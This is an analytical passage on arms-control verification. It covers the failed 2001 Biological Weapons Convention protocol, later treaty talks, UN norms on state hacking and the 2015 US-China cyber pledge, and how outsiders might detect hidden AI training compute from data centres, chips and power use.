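By spring 2001 Tóth, who also led these negotiations, had turned a text full of disputed passages into a compromise of about 200 pages. It would have created a permanent organisation with its own inspectors.

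| Measure | What would happen | What protected the host |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | Members would have to report biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites | No duty to include secret or commercial details |
| Random visits | Small teams would spend about two days at declared sites | About two weeks' notice, and the host would control access |
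| Clarification | Members could question a declaration | Written questions and talks would come before any visit |
| Challenge investigations | Teams would examine a suspected attack or search a suspected site, declared or not | A majority of the organisation's executive council had to approve a search of a site |

Managed access applied throughout, so a host could cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. During an investigation, a host that refused a request would have to make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

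Iraq's 79 monitored sites can illustrate how much random visits might find. Suppose inspectors chose ten of them at random in a year. They would miss all five of the important weapons sites only if all five fell among the 69 sites they did not visit. The chance of that is

(69 × 68 × 67 × 66 × 65) / (79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) ≈ 0.50

Inspectors would therefore have an even chance of reaching at least one weapons site. But they might not recognise it, as Al Hakam showed. If they had a one-in-four chance of recognising each weapons site they entered, their chance of detecting at least one would fall to about 15% a year. Over ten years at the same odds, it would rise to about 80%.

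Supporters of the protocol could find the second figure somewhat reassuring, because a large programme takes years to build and has to stay hidden throughout. Critics could answer that a cheating state would not declare its weapons plant, so random visits would never reach it. Someone would have to suspect the right building and persuade the executive council to approve a search.

### Practice inspections

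Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and several other countries ran practice inspections in the 1990s at vaccine plants, drug factories and government laboratories. British teams reported that they could usually tell from a site's layout, its records and talks with staff whether it matched its declared purpose. They also found that managed access could protect commercial secrets without making the visit useless. Sampling worried companies most, because a drug firm's valuable secret may be the organism itself, and a few living cells could be enough to copy it.

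These trials tested whether an honest company could show that it was honest. The hosts had volunteered and nobody was hiding a weapons programme, so the trials were a poor test of whether inspectors could catch cheating. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat came closer to testing that. They raised suspicions, but inspectors did not gain access to Russia's military institutes as a result.

### Why the United States rejected the text

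On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the protocol and that changes to the text could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify, would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and could weaken export controls.

The worry about national security mainly concerned biodefence. Scientists who design vaccines and detectors need to know which attacks would defeat those defences, and an enemy would want the same information. A visitor who learned which agents a laboratory was and wasn't studying might work out where the country's defences had gaps. The transparency-security trade-off therefore affects even a country with no biological weapons.

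Secret biodefence work could also look like cheating. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to test whether terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon was also planning to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials said all three projects were defensive and legal. None had appeared in the country's yearly declarations. Some arms control specialists thought building the bomblet broke the Convention, which bans weapons designed to deliver germs regardless of why they are built.

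Drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspections would expose their production methods. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that inspectors had been visiting chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without ruining the industry. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a stolen microbe, unlike a stolen chemical, can reproduce. The draft protocol partly addressed the companies' concern by letting the host of a random visit control access and decide whether inspectors could take samples.

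That concession strengthened Mahley's first argument. Visits on two weeks' notice, under the host's control, would have given little confidence that a determined government was complying. European governments replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier and provide a way to resolve doubts, not to prove innocence. They also complained that American negotiators had spent years narrowing the declarations and softening the visits, and that the United States then rejected the result for being weak.

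The United States was one of several obstacles. Iran and China, among others, disliked Western export controls, and Russia wanted lists and thresholds that might have narrowed the ban. The protocol might have failed even without Mahley's speech, which ended its chances. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown.

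### Accusations without investigators

A member that suspects a violation can still use the Convention's complaint procedures. In 1997 Cuba became the first to obtain a formal consultative meeting under Article V. It accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft the previous year. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make his position visible to a Cuban airliner. The diplomats who reviewed the evidence reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the matter was technically complex and time had passed.

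In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the American money paid for public health work and safer storage of dangerous organisms. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. A consultative meeting that September ended without agreement.

Russia then became the first member to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November 2022, Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto. The abstentions suggest that most of the Council did not find the evidence strong enough to act on, though some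 members may have wanted to avoid taking sides.

Georgia responded differently to similar Russian claims about a laboratory near its capital, Tbilisi. In 2018 it invited experts from 17 countries to visit the laboratory, and they reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia kept making the accusations, but the visit may still have reassured other governments, which had more reason to keep an open mind.

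### The working group of 2022

A month after the Security Council vote, the Convention's members agreed to discuss verification again. They set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group missed that date, partly because it works by consensus, so any member can hold up the text.

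The group had modest ambitions for verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 delegates clearly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. They disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some hoped to include the Convention's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. The chair's draft referred to "possible legally-binding measures", and some delegates replied that no effective verification system could be voluntary.

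On 18 August 2026 the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced that delegates had formally agreed 90.6% of the report's text. After the session ended three days later, the share agreed formally or informally was 93.5%, according to CBW Events. These percentages don't show how difficult the remaining text was to agree. On the session's first day, several delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and no paragraph would bind anyone unless the whole report passed.

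The hardest dispute was about trade. Some importing countries want a way to challenge governments that refuse them export licences for biological equipment, while exporters want to decide for themselves. Iraq's experience helps to explain why exporters will not give way. Iraq had signed a contract for a 5,000-litre fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, but could not get an export licence for it. It had to equip its Al Hakam plant with smaller tanks from veterinary laboratories and an older plant. The denial did not stop Iraq's biological weapons programme, but it probably limited how much Iraq could make.

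Delegates also had to settle whether new bodies would decide by consensus, what powers the annual meeting of members should have, and who could pay into a fund for cooperation. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions. In August the United States raised some of its own, including one to contributions from non-members such as the European Union. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

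The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

### An American proposal to use AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work.

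Software could help with several of the 21 measures that the experts studied in the 1990s. It could compare scientific papers, customs records, job advertisements and satellite images covering thousands of institutions, which no human staff could read in full. It might notice a discrepancy such as Iraq's 20 missing tonnes of growth media. But UNSCOM found that discrepancy because it could obtain information from supplier governments and demand records from Iraq. A government that does not have to hand over its records could leave out the incriminating ones. Other members would also have to trust a system that an American agency might have trained or might be able to adjust.

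Such a system could not rely on a fixed list of dangerous germs. At the August session, Meyer cited recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses never seen in nature. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. Iraq had already worked on a fungus that ruins wheat, as well as on anthrax.

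### Whether inspection could have worked

Inspectors have the best chance against a programme like Iraq's, which bought supplies abroad by the tonne and produced agents by the thousand litres. Even in Iraq, they succeeded with the backing of sanctions and with powers that no government has accepted voluntarily. The 2001 protocol would have given its inspectors much weaker powers. It might have made a large programme harder to hide, but a state could have kept a small one in an undeclared building with little risk that random visits would find it.

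A protocol would also have done little about the countries that worry Western governments most. North Korea would probably have refused to join or to admit inspectors, and Russia would probably have kept its military institutes closed. Most other governments had their own reasons to avoid the weapons, so the ban's record since 1975 depends far more on those reasons than on anyone's ability to check compliance.

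Inspectors might have been more useful to countries that were telling the truth. In 2022 Ukraine had no permanent international body that it could ask to examine its laboratories and publish the results. A clean report would not have stopped Russia's accusations, but it would have given the ten governments that abstained independent evidence instead of only the two sides' claims.

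## Rules for state hacking, 1998 to 2026

No government has offered to let foreign inspectors examine its hacking tools. Russia started talks on state hacking at the United Nations in 1998. They have produced eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. Outside the UN, the United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for their companies. The effect of that promise is easier to judge because a private security firm was already counting Chinese break-ins when the two presidents made it.

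### Why inspectors cannot count exploits

The most valuable exploits use zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. Showing an exploit to an inspector would let the other side have the flaw patched. Some users install patches months late, so the exploit might still work against them, but probably not against the military networks its owner most wanted to enter.

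In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) doubt that counting cyber weapons would help even if inspectors could do it. An owner can destroy a tool and then write it again. Many tools work against only one target, so two states with ten exploits each might be far from equal. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* points out that some code becomes a weapon only when someone uses it in a certain way, so it is also unclear what to count.

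Programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn where those networks were weak. Each side could instead rely on its own intelligence, but that would mean breaking into the other's networks, whereas a satellite can photograph a shipyard from outside. Borghard and Lonergan warn that a government that found an intruder might not be able to tell whether the intruder was checking compliance, spying for another reason or preparing an attack.

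The same access can serve all of these purposes. Porter's *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control Treaties* (2017) gives the example of software that spies on a military headquarters. The intruder might also use it to block the headquarters' orders or send false ones.

### Eleven voluntary norms

The General Assembly adopted Russia's first resolution on information security without a vote in December 1998. The resolution did little more than invite governments to submit their views. Russia hoped for a treaty. American officials suspected that Moscow wanted to restrict a field in which the United States was ahead. They also suspected that it wanted approval for censorship, because Russian proposals treated hostile information as a threat alongside hostile code.

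From 2004 the UN gave the subject to six successive groups of governmental experts, which could issue a report only if every member agreed. The first group failed to produce one. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to what states do online. The 2015 group, with experts from 20 countries, added eleven norms, which it called "voluntary, non-binding".

The best-known norm protects critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. According to UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its service to the public. But the norm applies only if the state acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", a condition that the summary in UN GGE (2015) omits. Another norm protects the emergency teams that respond to computer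 attacks. Both norms ban certain uses of hacking tools, so a state can follow them without giving up or disclosing any of its tools.

The experts also made violations harder to prove. They wrote that the origin of an attack in a state's territory or computers may be "insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state. This was technically sound, since hackers often route attacks through other countries, but an accused government could use it to deny responsibility.

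The next group broke up in 2017 without a report. *Back to Square One?*, an analysis from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes a dispute over how the law of war, the right of self-defence and the law of countermeasures apply to hacking. Countermeasures are steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's violation. Russia, China and Cuba objected to the proposed language, and Cuba argued that it would legitimise military retaliation.

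The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* records two explanations for the collapse. One is that the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text when Cuba refused at the last moment. The other is that the American, Russian and Chinese positions were irreconcilable. The second seems too strong, because a new group that included all three countries agreed on a report in 2021.

By then the UN was running two sets of talks. The United States backed an expert group, and Russia backed an open-ended working group that any member could join. Both reached consensus in 2021. The expert group's report explained the existing norms without adding new ones, which the group said added "a layer of understanding" to earlier findings. A second open-ended group kept the same eleven norms in its final report of July 2025 and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

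### A permanent forum

The Global Mechanism met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. It takes decisions by consensus, so any state can block one. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. Other governments thought states should first carry out the norms they already had.

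Delegates also argued about procedure, including how to appoint the leaders of two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries with weaker defences. The groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the Mechanism. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or investigate attacks, so the Mechanism lost some of the people best placed to report whether states were following the norms.

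The most practical result of the UN talks so far may be a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis. To take part, a state has to reveal contact details but nothing about what its hackers can do.

### Attacks on power grids and other infrastructure

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly unanimously called on states to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. These included NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and stopped work at ports, factories and hospitals around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russia has denied responsibility.

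The NotPetya damage outside Ukraine may have been accidental, in which case the word "intentionally" might excuse it. The power cuts are much harder to excuse. Russia could have argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine and that the law of war permitted them, but it would have had to admit causing them. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, another attack disabled satellite modems across Europe and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines.

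Hackers can also prepare an attack without breaking the norm. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the agencies were right, the hackers had not yet damaged anything. The *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the United States was placing software in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose, which President Trump denied.

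The major powers have rarely, if ever, used hacking to cause serious damage to each other's infrastructure in peacetime. The norm against such attacks may have contributed, but it applied equally to Ukraine and the United States, and Russian hackers cut off power only in Ukraine. Ukraine was much less able to retaliate, and Russia was already fighting there. Fear of retaliation therefore explains this restraint better than the norm does, as it does for the restraint in using gas during the Second World War.

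### A promise not to steal for companies

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant linked years of thefts from companies to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking in April 2015, and by the end of August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies and individuals.

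Xi Jinping visited Washington the next month. On 25 September Obama (2015) announced that the two governments had reached "a common understanding". Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in Brookings' *To hack or not to hack*.

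Because of the last phrase, the pledge did not cover most state hacking. Either government could still spy on the other's officials and armed forces, or steal weapon designs from a private defence contractor. Earlier in 2015 the United States had discovered the theft of some 22 million records from its Office of Personnel Management, and Chinese hackers could have repeated that operation without breaking the pledge. Porter adds that Chinese hackers continued to take health records from companies, as well as business intelligence probably meant to help Chinese firms in negotiations.

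The pledge did not require either side to disclose a capability or admit to past theft. Shortly before the visit, Xi had denied that China stole commercial secrets "in any form". Obama said that the United States did not do it either, and his 2014 directive on surveillance already forbade it, so the pledge required no change from American agencies. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues that China also gave up little, because it never acknowledged having anything to stop.

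The United States and China agreed to hold talks twice a year to review how quickly each answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. They also set up a hotline, which China said was working by August 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. Neither arrangement allowed one side to inspect the other.

### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity of 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It drew on the company's own investigations and data from security products on its customers' networks. It identified 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

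FireEye published a monthly graph for all 26 countries without listing the numbers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* give some approximate values. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017), a thesis by Chua, an American naval officer, estimates others from the graph.

| Month | Active compromises | Source of the figure |
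|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Dark Reading |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 | 10 | Chua |
| May 2016 | 3 | Chua |

The graph must count each compromise in every month that it lasted. Chua's trend line implies an average of roughly 40 a month, or about 1,600 over the 40 months, but FireEye found only 262 compromises in total, which implies that each lasted about six months on average. Some accounts mistakenly treat the monthly figures as new attacks.

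If the hackers had started no new break-ins after July 2015, and one in six of the existing ones had ended each month as usual, about 28 of the 40 would still have been active in September. The graph shows about 10, so the hackers probably also left networks they already occupied, unless an unusual number of victims happened to expel them at the same time.

The figures for 2016 are probably too low, because FireEye published its graph in June 2016, before many victims of recent break-ins would have noticed them. Mandiant's investigators reported that it typically took 146 days to discover an intruder in 2015. One critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor also thought the sample was too small to establish a trend. Porter, who worked for FireEye, replied that the company's customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies.

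The count also includes activity the pledge did not ban, such as ordinary spying and break-ins in which the hackers take nothing. After September 2015 FireEye still saw 13 Chinese groups inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. An analyst told Fortune, in *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), that intruders were still packaging files as if to remove them, but that the company had not seen them remove any in recent cases.

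### Why the break-ins fell

Most of the decline came before the pledge, in two steps. The number of active compromises fell steadily from August to December 2014, starting three months after prosecutors charged the Chinese officers. It then rose slightly before falling sharply in August and September 2015. The threat of sanctions explains only part of this second drop, because the *Washington Post* reported the sanctions plans on 30 August, when the count was already down to about 15. Chinese officials may have heard of the plans earlier, or, as FireEye suggests, they may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

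Xi also had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. Some army units seem to have stolen secrets for paying customers, and the 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the Shanghai unit to build a secret database. Xi's campaign against corruption made such work riskier, and by January 2015 investigators were examining 16 senior officers. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the pledge because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. The army's hackers moved to a new command at the end of 2015, too late for the reorganisation to have caused most of the fall, though preparations for it may have had some effect.

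Better concealment probably explains part of the decline. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, thought Chinese hackers had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which they took everything and sorted it later, to more careful theft. CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* cites unnamed American officials who said the indictments had pushed much of the work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. But Porter argues that theft on the old scale could not have continued without any victim or security company noticing. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also said in 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined.

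The Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking groups became inactive in the United States and Britain after Xi made similar promises to both countries, while their attacks on Russian targets rose sharply. Russia and China had themselves agreed in May 2015 not to attack each other's networks. The comparison is imperfect because much of the hacking in Russia was military espionage, which the American and British deals allowed. Still, it suggests that a promise not to hack did little by itself, and that China took its promise to the United States more seriously because Washington had threatened penalties.

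Chua thinks the pledge sped up a decline that was already under way. He compares a 57% fall in compromises from December 2014 to August 2015 with a 70% fall over the next nine months, to May 2016. This is weak evidence, because the later fall was from about 10 compromises to 3, and some from the final months had probably not yet been discovered. A better argument for the pledge is that compromises had started to rise again after December 2014 but did not do so after Xi's visit. The pledge and the continuing threat of sanctions may have helped to keep the number low.

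The Group of Twenty large economies accepted the pledge's rule against commercial theft in November 2015, and by mid-2017 China had made similar commitments to Australia and Canada.

### Companies as monitors

A security company can publish what it finds on its customers' networks without exposing a government's sources. Fear of exposing its sources had kept Washington from saying which Soviet telemetry it needed. Porter argues that public evidence of a general decline in break-ins also kept a few ambiguous cases from dominating the debate over whether China was complying.

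FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking, since it sold protection against hackers. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the decline.

Companies have limits as monitors, however. They mainly see their own customers' networks, and they often have to guess why an intruder took a file. FireEye, for example, found hackers collecting data on navigation technology, which could have served an army or a manufacturer. Publishing evidence also helps hackers hide. One group had used much the same tools since 2009 but replaced many of them after a report exposed one of them in late 2014.

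China also had little reason to trust an American company's account of American behaviour. Western governments, in turn, seldom accept the accusations that Chinese security firms have published against the NSA and the CIA. A company can therefore help its own side decide whether a rival is complying, but it cannot easily persuade both sides.

### Renewed theft

By 2018 American agencies disagreed about whether the pledge was still working. In March the US trade representative concluded that China was still supporting theft from American companies' networks, and the Trump administration used this finding to justify tariffs. That summer, a report from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center implied that the pledge might have had its intended effect, according to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018). CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found few known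 intrusions that obviously broke the terms, partly because the terms were ambiguous.

The evidence against China grew stronger that autumn. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and so gain access to those firms' data. Britain and other allies joined the accusation. In July 2020 prosecutors charged two more hackers, who they said had stolen from hundreds of companies over a decade, sometimes for the ministry and sometimes for personal profit. The defendants remained out of reach in China, so no court has tested the evidence.

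The trade war may have weakened the pledge, because China had less to lose from American penalties once the United States was imposing tariffs. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since the thefts through management companies began before the tariffs.

No comparable public count has followed FireEye's, so nobody outside government can say whether commercial theft returned to its old level. Recorded Future (2023), a security firm, reported that Chinese state hackers had become much stealthier. The hackers routed attacks through networks that hid their origin and used software already installed on the victim's computers, which leaves less evidence. A count like FireEye's would be less reliable today. Some of the largest operations since then, such as the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies revealed in 2024, appear to be political espionage, which the pledge allowed.

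### Deciding which flaws to report

Governments can also reduce the danger from their own stockpiles without negotiating. An agency that finds a zero-day can keep it for hacking or report it to the software's maker. Reporting it protects everyone, including the agency's targets. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* says a country should collect as many zero-days as it can if it thinks hacking others serves its interests, and stop collecting them if it doesn't. The United States has tried to decide case by case which flaws to disclose.

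The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process dates from 2010, and the government published its rules in 2017. Intelligence agencies and civilian departments decide whether to disclose a software flaw by considering how widely people use the software, how useful the flaw is and how likely others are to find it. The rules favour disclosure in most cases but have exceptions, including for flaws that the government has promised a supplier to keep secret.

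Estimates of how often others find the same software flaw vary widely. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, put the chance at about 5.7% a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20%. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 25% at a yearly rate of 5.7%, and 56% at a rate of 15%. AI models that find flaws could raise the rate.

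Secret exploits can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after learning that someone had stolen its exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States later attributed to North Korea, used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack used it in June.

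The process has led to some disclosures. The NSA said in 2015 that it had reported 91% of the flaws that passed through its internal review. The other 9% may have included the most valuable ones, and the figure did not show how long the agency had used a flaw before reporting it. The government later said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had previously decided to keep. Outsiders do not know the size of the stockpile, so they cannot tell whether 39 is a large share of it.

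Britain has published a similar process. Since September 2021, China has instead required companies there to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could let Chinese intelligence see some of them before a patch exists. Recorded Future lists changes in China's rules on software flaws among the likely influences on Chinese hackers' methods.

### Export controls on intrusion software

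In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, agreed to control exports of systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software. They mainly wanted to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They did not control the intrusion software itself, because anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might then have needed a licence. Each government had to write its own rules to carry out the agreement.

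In 2015 the United States proposed export rules to implement the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw, and the government withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the arrangement's members exempted the exchange of information needed to report flaws or respond to attacks. American rules took effect in 2022.

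The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls gave European governments some power over the spyware trade. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that had sold spyware to governments with poor human rights records. But Israel and China are not members of the arrangement. Israel runs its own licensing system and allowed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* cites NSO as a reason to doubt that private companies would support limits on hacking. An American trade blacklist hurt NSO's business after November 2021, although its products had been legal to export.

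The controls did much less to restrain states that write their own tools. Porter points out that hackers increasingly combine small pieces of software or use legitimate programs such as PowerShell, which comes with Windows. The milling machines that CoCom controlled weighed many tonnes and came from a few factories. Customs officers have little chance of stopping an exploit, because its owner can send it abroad in seconds and still keep a copy.

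## What can be hidden in advanced AI, as of December 2026

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on thousands of specialised chips. These chips need power, cooling and large buildings, which make this part of an AI programme conspicuous. But the finished weights are just files, which are easy to copy, and perhaps only a small team knows the methods that produced them.

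### Chips, power and buildings

In late November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, listed 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.2 gigawatts and the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement.

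Epoch AI finds most of the AI data centres it tracks from news reports, permits and commercial satellite images. It looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It then counts and measures the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power its computers use. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

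The method also works in China. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was running, partly because its fans had left coloured smears in an image, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres but has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

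Analysts can still misread a building. Epoch once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and calculated an impossible figure of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Few of the missing sites are likely to be secret, because Epoch concentrates on large, recent and mostly American sites, and its coverage grows as it does more research. An intelligence agency with better satellites and more staff could presumably find many more.

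A deliberately hidden site would have to be fairly small. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare how facilities of different sizes look from outside. The last column of the table below adds a rough calculation of how much training each could do in two years. It assumes that a chip sustains 40% of its peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Two years is about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each chip would perform

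0.4 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (6.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²² operations

| H100-equivalents | Rough power use | What an outsider would see | Operations in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site that would be difficult to conceal | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of its size | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 5 × 10²⁵ |
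| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts. They rely mainly on one test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to hide the buildings. They could not rule out that an owner who did try could hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

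Parshall (2026) is more optimistic in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* because he considers what a country's electricity companies could find. A training run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, including cooling. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask a load that big. Even 16 chips use as much electricity as 20 households, and they keep running at night, when most businesses are closed. But a foreign government could see the meter data only if the host country shared it or the foreign government stole it. Parshall's figures are therefore a better guide to what a government could learn about its own territory than to what it could learn about a rival's.

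Hidden projects will also need fewer chips as training methods improve. Parshall assumes that training efficiency currently triples each year. At that rate, a result that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 2,200 in two years, few enough to go undetected by satellite.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A few companies make the most advanced chips, so outsiders can estimate the world total from sales figures and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counted 20.2 million chips and had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because the missing chips probably have many owners.

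The limit will also rise as companies make more chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. If the share of capacity that is unaccounted for stayed the same, a gap equal to a million of today's chips would grow to 2.6 million in a year.

Outsiders know less about where the chips are than about how many exist. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in breach of American export controls, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the difference equals 16 sites the size of Horinger.

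### What the machines are doing

A photograph can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos. Parshall reports that training has a distinctive rhythm of power use, so someone with access to a site's meter could tell training from ordinary use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that developers can also divide a run among smaller sites, which makes an undeclared run harder to find.

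The owner of a building may not be the one using the chips in it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Which sites they use, and how much of each, is often secret. In September 2026 Epoch began publishing estimates of how much capacity five large developers use for research, training and serving customers, but these are company-wide and cannot confirm that a particular run took place.

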